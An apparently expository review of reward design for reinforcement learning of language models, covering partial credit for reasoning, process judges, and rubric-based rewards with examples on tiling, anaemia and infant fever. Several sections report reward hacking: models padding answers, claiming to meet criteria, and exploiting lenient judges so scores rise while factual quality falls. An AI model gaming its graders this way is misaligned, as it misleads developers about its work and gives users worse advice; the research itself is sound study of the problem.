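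How much this matters depends on what the reasoning is for. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it, and mathematicians also tidy up their proofs before publishing them. But a developer who wants to predict how well the model will handle a different floor needs to know whether it multiplied the sides or remembered the price. The developer can test that better by changing the numbers in the question than by reading the working more closely.

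Training can also affect how easy the reasoning is to read. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model rewarded only for its process wrote longer reasoning than models whose reward also depended on the answer, and its reasoning often contained contradictions.

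## Giving credit for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

A hard gate stops a developer from rewarding persuasive wrong answers, but it also gives no credit for any good reasoning in them. Script C, which goes wrong only in its final multiplication, scores 0, the same as a page of nonsense. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize rewarding answers alone, because a near miss gets no more reward than an immediate failure.

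Solutions that end in a wrong answer often begin with useful, correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, had a judge examine 3,000 wrong solutions that a small model wrote during training. In 88% of them, the judge found at least one correct step before the first error, and on average this correct opening made up 34% of the solution. The researchers then tested such openings on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, all 32 of the model's attempts from scratch failed, but it reached the right answer when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The comparison favors the openings because the model had 32 tries from each one, which could total 1,024 tries on a single problem, but only 32 from scratch.

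### When the gate never opens

If every sampled answer is wrong, every gated score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Verma describes this happening in about 70% of training steps for a model with 32 billion parameters, which was training on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. The run looked so unproductive that Verma drafted the order to stop it, but in the steps where some answers were right, the average reward was 0.48.

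On a harder task, the gate may rarely open, and a smooth gate is no better if the outcome score is close to zero on almost every attempt. Verma suggests training the model on worked examples first, giving partial credit for the outcome, or starting with easier tasks.

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried the first and third of these, but without a gated process score. Three small models had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of equations written as sentences, or answer "Unknown" if a missing equation made this impossible, as it did in half the problems.

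| Training | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Worked examples, then GRPO | 52.5% | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Easier problems, then GRPO | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| GRPO with a correct solution in every group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% |

Worked examples helped little. On a second task, in logic, the 1.7B model scored 64.3% with them and 78.3% with GRPO alone. Easier problems, with 5 prices instead of 15, greatly improved two of the models but did not help the smallest. When the easier problems had 8 prices, the 3B model failed completely. So easier problems help only if the developer finds ones that the particular model can sometimes solve.

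The last row shows the researchers' own method, which adds a correct solution to each group of sampled answers so that no group is entirely wrong. All three models improved, but the method requires a full worked solution to every problem.

A developer can also make only some rewards depend on success. For an agent that uses websites, Verma recommends penalizing unsafe or repeated actions even when the task fails, and rewarding progress that software can verify, such as a form filled in with the right values. Only extras, such as a reward for finishing in fewer steps, depend on completing the task.

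### Credit up to the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues directly reward the correct steps at the start of a wrong answer. Their judge reads the working only when the answer is wrong, as many examiners do. Every token in a right answer scores 1. In a wrong answer, tokens before the first faulty step score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The algorithm averages the scores within each answer, then averages those results across the group of answers and subtracts that group average from each token's score.

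Suppose all eight answers in a group are like script C, with the first half correct. Each answer averages 0.25, so training reinforces the correct half at +0.25 and discourages the other half at −0.25, whereas with a gate the model would have learned nothing from this group.

The credit a correct line gets also depends on the other answers in the group. If six of the eight answers are right and two are like C, the group average is 0.81, and even C's correct line gets −0.31. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried raising such negative values to zero. This helped their instruction-tuned model, but both of their base models (which had no training in following instructions) did better without it.

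The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | 4B base model | 8B base model | 4B instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Answer plus average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Credit up to the first error | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

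The new method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the second row is the fairest comparison. The new method beats it by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, a modest but consistent gain across the three models. The additive reward in the third row put 80% of its weight on the step scores, so its poor results don't rule out that a sum with more balanced weights would work better.

This method depends on finding the error. The judge scores each step, and the first one below 0.8 counts as the error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known errors, the judge picked the exact step in 63.2% of cases, an earlier step in 25.0% and a later one in 7.3%, and it found no error in the other 4.5%. An early pick rewards only correct steps, but it also counts later correct steps as part of the failure, so Liu, Yu and colleagues seem too generous in regarding it as harmless. A late pick is worse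 because it rewards the error.

When all the text before the first error earned credit, the trained model also learned to split its work into many tiny steps, so that less of its text fell inside the faulty one. It used 26 steps on one problem, while a model trained with a corrected reward used 4. The correction withholds credit from the text just before the first error, excluding as many tokens as the question contains. It raised the 4B base model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%. A script as short as C would earn no credit under this correction, because "3 × 6 = 18" is shorter than the question.

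The size of the credit matters less, within limits. Values from 0.3 to 0.7 gave almost identical results, but at 0.9 accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO. Credit that high rewards a good start nearly as much as a right answer, so training does little to encourage finishing the solution.

Jiang and colleagues apply the same principle without a judge. Another model turns a worked solution into a series of smaller problems with checkable answers, ending with the original problem. The model in training answers them all in one response and earns credit only up to its first failure, so a right answer after a wrong one earns nothing. The algorithm compares answers to each part separately, so the model can learn from the early parts even if it never solves the last. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 4.1 points higher than with GRPO for a 4B model and 1.9 points higher for a 14B one. Because the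 software checks only the answer to each part, script D would still earn credit for an area of 18.

### Rewarding each step by the chance of success

Finding a single error forces the judge into a yes-or-no decision about each step. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use probabilities instead, in a method they call conditional reward modeling. For each step t, the judge estimates h(t), the chance that the solution goes wrong at that step if it hasn't gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means reaching a point from which the solution can no longer arrive at the right answer. The chance of success after T steps is

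S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is the natural logarithm of 1 − h(t). Adding up the rewards therefore gives the logarithm of the chance of success. For example:

| Step | Chance of going wrong here | Chance of success so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.51 | −0.11 |

The doubtful second step receives most of the penalty. If it contained an obvious error, with h = 0.98, its reward would be −3.91 and the chance of success would fall to about 2%, while the first step's reward would stay at −0.05. No step's reward can exceed 0, so padding can't raise the total the way it could when Gao and colleagues summed positive scores.

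A 7B model trained with conditional reward modeling, and no check of its answers, averaged 48.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. The same model averaged about 37% when trained with either of two other process judges, which it exploited by writing long, repetitive text. Adding an answer check to conditional reward modeling raised the average to 49.7%. Some of the benchmarks have only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

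The judge needs some solutions in which the first wrong step is labelled. When Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the best of 128 answers, its picks were correct 38.2% of the time without such labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues justify the reward with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem about intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem applies only if the intermediate rewards cancel by the end, and here they add up to the judge's estimate of success. The model is therefore trained to raise that estimate, and the result is only as good as the estimate. Script D also doesn't count as going wrong under their definition, because it arrives at £126. The judge is trained to give every solution with a right answer a high chance of success, so it isn't designed to catch unsound reasoning that reaches a right answer.

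### Partly right outcomes

A developer who distrusts judges can give partial credit for the outcome. A program that passes nine of ten tests might score 0.9, and one that passes two might score 0.2. The model can then learn from the differences in score among failing programs, without anyone assessing the reasoning. For questions with several correct items, the score can be the overlap between the model's list and the correct one.

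A partly right outcome may not be a step towards a right one. For example, a program that is supposed to recognize perfect squares can pass most of its tests by always answering "no" if most of the test numbers aren't squares. Verma considers this risk low for locating an object in an image, where overlap with the correct region is essentially the goal, and higher for code and numerical answers.

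In the tiling question, scoring answers by how close they are to the correct number would rank a misunderstanding above a slip in multiplication. Script C's slip gives £116, which is 7.9% below the correct £126. On the 3 by 5 metre floor, D's mistaken method of adding the sides gives £112, which is 6.7% above the correct £105.

### What counts after an error

Exam boards' follow-through marks go further than any of these methods because they can credit correct work that starts from a wrong value. For example, if the tiles also cost £20 to deliver, making the right total £146, a student who makes C's slip before adding the delivery charge can still earn credit for adding it correctly.

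| Scheme | 3 × 6 = 18 | 18 × 7 = 116 | 116 + 20 = 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marks with follow-through | Credit | Credit for method only | Credit |
| Hard gate | None | None | None |
| Credit up to the first error | Credit | None | None |
| Checkable subproblems | Credit | None | None |
| Conditional reward modeling | Almost no penalty | Large penalty | Unclear |

A graded outcome gives one score to the whole script, based on £136, and ignores how the student got there.

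The entry for conditional reward modeling is unclear because the method's definition and its training data suggest different answers. The method defines h(3) as the chance that the third step goes wrong if the first two were right, which is nearly what an examiner assesses when following an error through. But the training labels mark only the first wrong step, so the judge learns little about the steps after it.

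Because the first-error method withholds credit after an error, it discourages the correct step of adding the delivery charge along with the bad multiplication. If other answers in the group are right, they reinforce the correct step and offset much of this effect, but on the hardest problems the group may contain no right answers.

Jiang and colleagues accept that drawback because independent credit for later parts could teach a model to skip the earlier ones. Exam boards face the same problem when a mistake makes the remaining work easier, but the risk is greater with a model than with a student who sits an exam once, because the model makes thousands of attempts and training reinforces any shortcut that earns credit. Follow-through would also require a judge that could redo each later step from the wrong value. Software could do that for simple arithmetic, which seems worth trying.

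### Where no process reward helped

Liu, Dhole and colleagues also tried many process rewards on their two tasks. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags, and scored the steps with a judge, by matching intermediate values, or by measuring the model's uncertainty. They applied the process reward to the reasoning alone or mixed it with the reward for the answer. None of these rewards gave a useful signal for any of the three models, and even a plausible reward for one task didn't suit the other.

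This is a reason not to expect process rewards to rescue a model that is failing completely. It is weaker evidence about the methods above, because the researchers give no figures and don't describe testing credit up to the first error or conditional reward modeling. The models were also very small for the problems. Before training, they solved fewer than 1% of the price problems with numerical answers.

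Tu and colleagues argue more broadly, from their 46 test problems, that process rewards on wrong answers introduce "substantial false training signals". Their judge gave one rating to the whole solution, so any credit for a good beginning also reinforced the bad ending. The objection is weaker against a method that rates the two parts separately, provided it finds the error.

### Paying a model to admit that it is stuck

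A model that can't finish a problem could say so and report what it has established. For instance, it could say that the floor has an area of 18 square metres but that it can't find the cost. Someone using the answer would much rather have this than an invented price, but under a hard gate the report earns 0.

In the earlier incentive calculation, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earned 0.18 on average, so the honest report is the better choice only if it earns more than that. In general, the reward for a report must exceed the chance that a guess is right multiplied by the reward for a right guess. The developer could instead leave the reward for a report at 0 and deduct more than 0.24 for each wrong answer, which would make the average reward for guessing negative.

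The reward for giving up also has an upper limit. If a serious attempt would succeed 15% of the time and earn 1.0 when it did, its expected reward would be 0.15, so a reward of 0.2 for giving up would discourage it. In this example, no reward for giving up can both deter guessing and keep the model trying, because a guess has a higher expected reward than a serious attempt.

GRPO makes the balance harder to get right. If a group contains four reports rewarded 0.2 each and four wrong guesses rewarded 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. A reward of 0.01 for each report would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's size. On problems the model almost never solves, even a tiny reward pushes it strongly towards giving up.

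The models that answered "Unknown" to every price problem are an extreme example of this. "Unknown" was the correct answer half the time, while their attempts at a numerical answer almost always failed, so they stopped trying to work out a number. They were rewarded for correct answers rather than for honesty, but the incentive was similar.

Basing credit on how much the report establishes would be safer. With a maximum of 0.4, a report that correctly gets halfway would earn 0.2, just above the value of the guess, and one that establishes nothing would earn 0. The steps would have to be checked by a judge or against a reference solution, or the model could earn credit for claims it hadn't proved.

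None of the methods above, as they stand, rewards an honest report of stopping without an answer. In conditional reward modeling, stopping ends any chance of success, so an accurate judge would penalize it more than a guess. In the first-error method, every token scores 0 when Liu, Yu and colleagues' judge finds no error in a response that lacks the right answer. An honest report with flawless partial work could therefore earn nothing, while the same work followed by a bad guess would earn credit for everything before the guess. A developer who wanted honest reports would have to add an exception for work that stops before it goes wrong.

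## How models exploit rubric checklists

An outcome gate needs a final answer that software can check, and many questions don't have one. If a patient asks why mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and when to worry about it, no program can reliably tell the many good responses from the bad ones. Developers who train models on such questions often use an analytic rubric, which lists separate criteria for a good response to each question. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) explain that people can read such criteria, unlike a single unexplained score, and that developers can use them to control what they reward.

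A judge, usually another language model, reads the response and gives a yes or no for each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the rubric for the anaemia question gives a weight of 5 to explaining the cause, 3 to listing three warning signs and 2 to advising the patient to see a doctor. A response that explains the cause, recommends a doctor and lists only two warning signs should score 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the warning signs criterion as met, the response scores 1.0. Shan and Shao call yes-or-no checklists easy to add up but coarse. In this example, the judge can't give partial credit for listing two of the three signs.

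With no gate, the judge's verdicts are the whole reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this reward can go wrong. The judge may credit something that isn't in the response, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the rest of the response is true.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

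To study the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. They trained it once in each field with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not affect training.

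Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the ones all three members reject have a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Field | Wrong credit before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
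|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So although the judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten before training, most of the new credit it gave in medicine was for things the panel couldn't find. In larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

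*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. GRPO cancels any bonus that a whole group of responses shares. The harmful biases are the ones that depend on what the model writes, because the model can learn to write more of whatever raises its score.

The exploitation rate can also rise without the model finding new ways to fool the judge. If real improvements run out while the judge keeps making errors at the same pace, errors will make up a larger share of the new credit. A related measure in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this by counting every criterion that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

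But other results also suggest that the model trained with the weak judge got worse later in training. The panel's average score for its medical responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to about 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, the same model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge helped at first, but that judge's scores didn't show when to stop. Running the panel's three expensive judges at every check would show this. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the trained model's own probabilities.

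The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret, because some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures, with 100 for perfect agreement. In medicine, the strong training judge scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members, which scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The results in science were similar. The weak judge was clearly worse, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

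### Three ways to credit what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three patterns.

One criterion in their rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the response to say that during pregnancy, plasma (the liquid part of blood) increases more than red cells do, which dilutes the blood. The responses below are invented.

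| What the judge accepts | Share of cases | A response that might wrongly get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Content that the response doesn't state | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and leaves the judge to supply the reason |
| A loosely related claim | 29.4% | Says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy |

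The first pattern is the most common, even though the instructions told the judges to credit a criterion only if every part of it was met. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. Two judges, both from OpenAI, are limited evidence, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports similar mistakes by newer models. One rubric asked for similar software tests to be merged into a single reusable one. GPT-5.4, a member of Mahmoud's panel, saw that some had been merged but missed that others had not. Where a rubric required Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro credited a response in English because the user had written in English.

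The second pattern resembles how the physics instructors graded when they assumed correct thinking behind a bare answer. In both cases the grader accepts the burden of proof and fills in the missing reasoning. Human examiners disagree about how much to fill in. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that applied the right section of the law without naming it. Two examiners gave it 7 and 8, and a third gave it 1. Three language models gave scores in between, closer to the two higher ones, and each supplied the missing section number in its explanation.

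Yet the two kinds of generosity encourage students to write little and models to write a lot. Many of the teaching assistants who graded physics started from full marks and took points off for visible errors, whereas a judge using a checklist starts from zero and adds points for whatever it finds. In medicine, responses became about four times as long during training with the weak judge and nearly three times as long with the strong one.

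### Credit for empty assurances

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, study an extreme form of the second pattern, which they call vacuous credit. The judge marks a criterion as met although the required information or action is entirely absent. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says that guidelines differ between regions, but it neither asks for the patient's location nor gives a schedule. The judge still awards the credit for location.

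Fan and Yoon tested how much such credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion from 1,000 responses from training, leaving the general statements. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general statements from the same responses and left the required content.

| Judge | Credit kept after losing the required content | Credit kept after losing general statements |
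|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content made only about 11 percentage points more difference than removing filler did. The test relies on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant, and any traces it left would make the judges look worse than they are. However, only a lot of careless editing would explain figures this high.

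A single award of this kind can reverse the training signal in GRPO. Suppose that asking for the patient's location is worth 0.4. Three responses ask for it and get 0.1 for other things, so each scores 0.5. A fourth doesn't ask but gets 0.3 for other things. If the judge grades correctly, the fourth response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. If the judge wrongly gives the fourth response the 0.4 for location, its score rises to 0.7 and its advantage becomes +1.73, while the three that asked get −0.58.

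When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench conversations, its training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave it lower and lower scores. They blame loosely worded criteria as well as careless judging. If a criterion says the response "considers the patient's location", a judge may give credit for a remark about regional differences, whereas "asks for the patient's location" makes the missing action easier to spot. To fix this, they rewrite such criteria during training. The judge also scores separately whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and a criterion can't earn more than its lowest score. Removing these evidence checks lowered results by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another, but they ran each version only once, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

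*OPD Before RL* found that a model can also earn credit just by claiming to have done what the rubric asks. Late in one of the paper's training runs, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the score couldn't distinguish responses in those groups that gave the required explanation from ones that only claimed to.

### A better judge and a worse response

Even a judge that never made these mistakes could reward the wrong thing, because it would still be applying the rubric. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

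The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When judging without the rubric, the judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions favor nearly the opposite of what the rubrics reward, so they probably account for part of the reversal. No doctors compared the responses. Factual correctness fell by the equivalent of roughly one more false claim per response on the judges' scale. This is the most worrying result, since few people would give up correctness for completeness.

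Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

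With those weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points out of 100 to the rubric score. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about avoiding errors, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, for a net gain of about 9.

A model can meet more of a rubric's criteria without giving better responses. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion, yet judges without the rubric rated the trained model slightly lower for safety. Advice to see a doctor is easy to add to any response, but it seldom makes a bad response safer.

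As the model met more of the criteria for what to include, its responses to the same question got longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the increase in false claims probably came from making more claims rather than from taking less care with each one. The rubric barely penalized these errors. Exam boards deal with this by deducting a mark when a student adds a wrong angle to two right ones.

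These are correlations from one training run per setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with heavier penalties to test whether that fixed the problem. A stronger judge did reduce it. The overall rating fell less than half as far as with the weak judge, and in science it fell only slightly, although the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the criterion scores, which lets a response offset failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, and changes how the scores are combined.

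### Students who write to the criteria

University teachers had the same problem long before anyone trained a model on a rubric. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that any list of criteria for open-ended work is only a sample of what matters. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 and could have added more. An essay can therefore do well on every listed criterion and still strike an experienced marker as mediocre.

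Under Sadler's demanding test, a set of criteria fails if anyone can find or create work that is strong on every criterion but not good, or outstanding work that falls short on some. Training a model against a rubric is an efficient way to search for the first kind of work. Mahmoud and colleagues seem to have found many examples, although their trained model was still far from meeting every criterion.

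Sadler describes human markers who notice that the total doesn't match their overall impression and quietly adjust the scores for individual criteria until it does. Sadler thinks this makes the marking less honest, since students believe that the criteria decided the grade. But it also means that a student who games the checklist may still get a low grade. A checklist judge that gives separate verdicts for software to add up has no chance to adjust the scores in this way.

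Sadler's argument about how grading works draws on conversations with academics rather than measurements of what students do. For *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (2005), Torrance, Colley and colleagues interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, across colleges, school sixth forms, workplaces and adult education in England and Wales. Tutors broke the official criteria down into templates and bullet points, and students redrafted their work until it met the criteria. "You read their comments and try to do what they say", one student explained. A physical education tutor said that students could explain things in their own way but that examiners wanted technical terms, so the staff had drafted a crib sheet of words to use.

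Some assessors even helped produce the evidence they were assessing. One asked an apprentice mechanic why brake pipes rust on the inside. The apprentice guessed that the fluid gets warm, and the assessor led him to the answer "water" and supplied the rest of the explanation. Torrance and colleagues warn that "criteria compliance" can replace learning. *Assessment as learning?* (Torrance, 2007) reports on the same study, so it isn't independent evidence.

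The interviews are good evidence that students and tutors worked closely to the criteria, but much weaker evidence that this reduced learning. The study had no comparison group that didn't know the criteria, and no measure of learning apart from the awards. Torrance and colleagues also credit clearer criteria with keeping more people in education and helping them gain qualifications. Jönsson and Prins write in *Transparency in Assessment* that research suggests sharing criteria can improve students' performance and reduce their anxiety, while the harms are mostly feared rather than demonstrated. The experiments with models give stronger evidence about harm because they compare the same model before and after training, with judges who can ignore the rubric.

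Students also read the criteria beforehand, while Mahmoud's model had to learn what they rewarded from its scores alone. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical criteria as instructions, the panel scored its responses at 0.75, about twice the best score it reached when trained with the weak judge. A student who has the mark scheme can probably learn to satisfy it much faster than a model in training, but may also want to understand the subject.

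## Combining criteria so that easy points cannot replace essential ones

Most rubric rewards add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets. A response can therefore miss the most important criterion and make up the points on easier ones, even if every criterion is sensible and the judge makes no mistakes.

### A higher score for worse advice

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric has five criteria, with weights that add up to 10:

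- tells the parent to get urgent medical care (3)
- lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing (2)
- explains how to take a baby's temperature (2)
- gives advice about feeding (2)
- gives advice about clothing (1)

A careful response that recommends urgent care and lists the warning signs earns 0.5. A brief response that says only to take the baby to hospital now earns 0.3. A long response covers everything except urgent care and adds that most fevers pass in a few days. It earns 0.7, although it is the only one that could put the baby in danger. If GRPO compared these three, the long response would get an advantage of +1.22, the careful one 0 and the brief one −1.22.

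*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this kind of damage in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with a weighted sum. The paper measured coverage with detailed criteria written for each question, like the ones used in training. It measured appropriateness with criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

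The paper then changed one thing at a time. Every trained model in this table is an average of three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
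| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either. If 4 of 30 equally weighted criteria are critical, tripling their weights raises their share of the total from 13% to 32%, so the other criteria still determine most of the reward.

Grouping the criteria or scoring the whole list at once recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without reducing coverage, even though both kept the wording of every criterion. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did. The result doesn't depend on that judge, since GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, gave lower scores but ranked the models similarly (33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the weighted sum and 20.3 for ProRubric).

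The choice of criteria still matters. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 after adding one criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. That gain is nearly as large as the gain from changing how the criteria combine, though the new criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Adding it to ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 43.1.

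The effect also varies by subject. On a different set of appropriateness criteria, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The paper gives no settled explanation for the improvement in writing.

### Groups that count only when complete

In ProRubric, the paper's own method, a language model sorts each question's criteria before training into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good response achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail however good the rest of the response is. The judge gives each group a single pass or fail, and a group that passes earns the combined weight of its criteria.

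The criteria in the fever example could be split into two groups worth 5 points each, one for urgent care and warning signs and one for the three pieces of home-care advice. A response could fail the home-care group if it encourages the parent to wait.

| Response | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clause | Urgent care essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
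| Long | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Grouping alone takes away the long response's lead but leaves it level with the careful one. The failure clause then removes its remaining points.

A little algebra shows how grouping changes the incentive. Suppose a group has weight W and the model meets its criteria independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The group's expected reward is

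W × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

so raising p₁ by a small amount d adds

d × W × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product p₂ × … × pₙ is the chance that the response meets all the other criteria in the group, so meeting the first criterion adds to the score in proportion to that chance. Under a weighted sum, meeting it adds its weight regardless of what else the response contains.

Suppose the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to recommend urgent care. Under the weighted sum, its expected reward rises by 0.03. With groups, it rises by 0.045 if the model lists the warning signs 90% of the time, but by only 0.01 if it lists them 20% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards improvement on one criterion most when the model already meets the rest of the group, and very little when it usually fails the rest. These figures assume the criteria are independent, but in practice a model that recognizes an emergency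 is more likely to meet both.

An outcome gate is the same rule with the right answer as the essential criterion, so the credit that better reasoning earns on average is proportional to the chance of a right answer. Under most gates, though, a right answer still earns something when the reasoning is bad, whereas a criterion in a group earns credit only if all the others are met. Dependent marks in exams are like most gates in this respect, because a student can earn the first mark without the second. If examiners treated all three marks for the tiling question as one group, script C would lose both of its method marks for a slip in multiplication.

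A developer can apply the one-directional rule to a rubric by choosing which criteria are essential, as in the last column of the table. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Failing one essential criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces the whole reward to zero. Their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained on right answers alone, but their method also changed how the judge worked and how the scores were scaled. In *RUBAS* (2026), which is about the safety of AI agents, breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives only one part of the rubric a penalty score, and the other parts still count.

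ProRubric has no essential group, so points earned in one group can make up for points lost in another. One of its examples is a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the original 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A response that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. Making the emergency group essential would prevent this.

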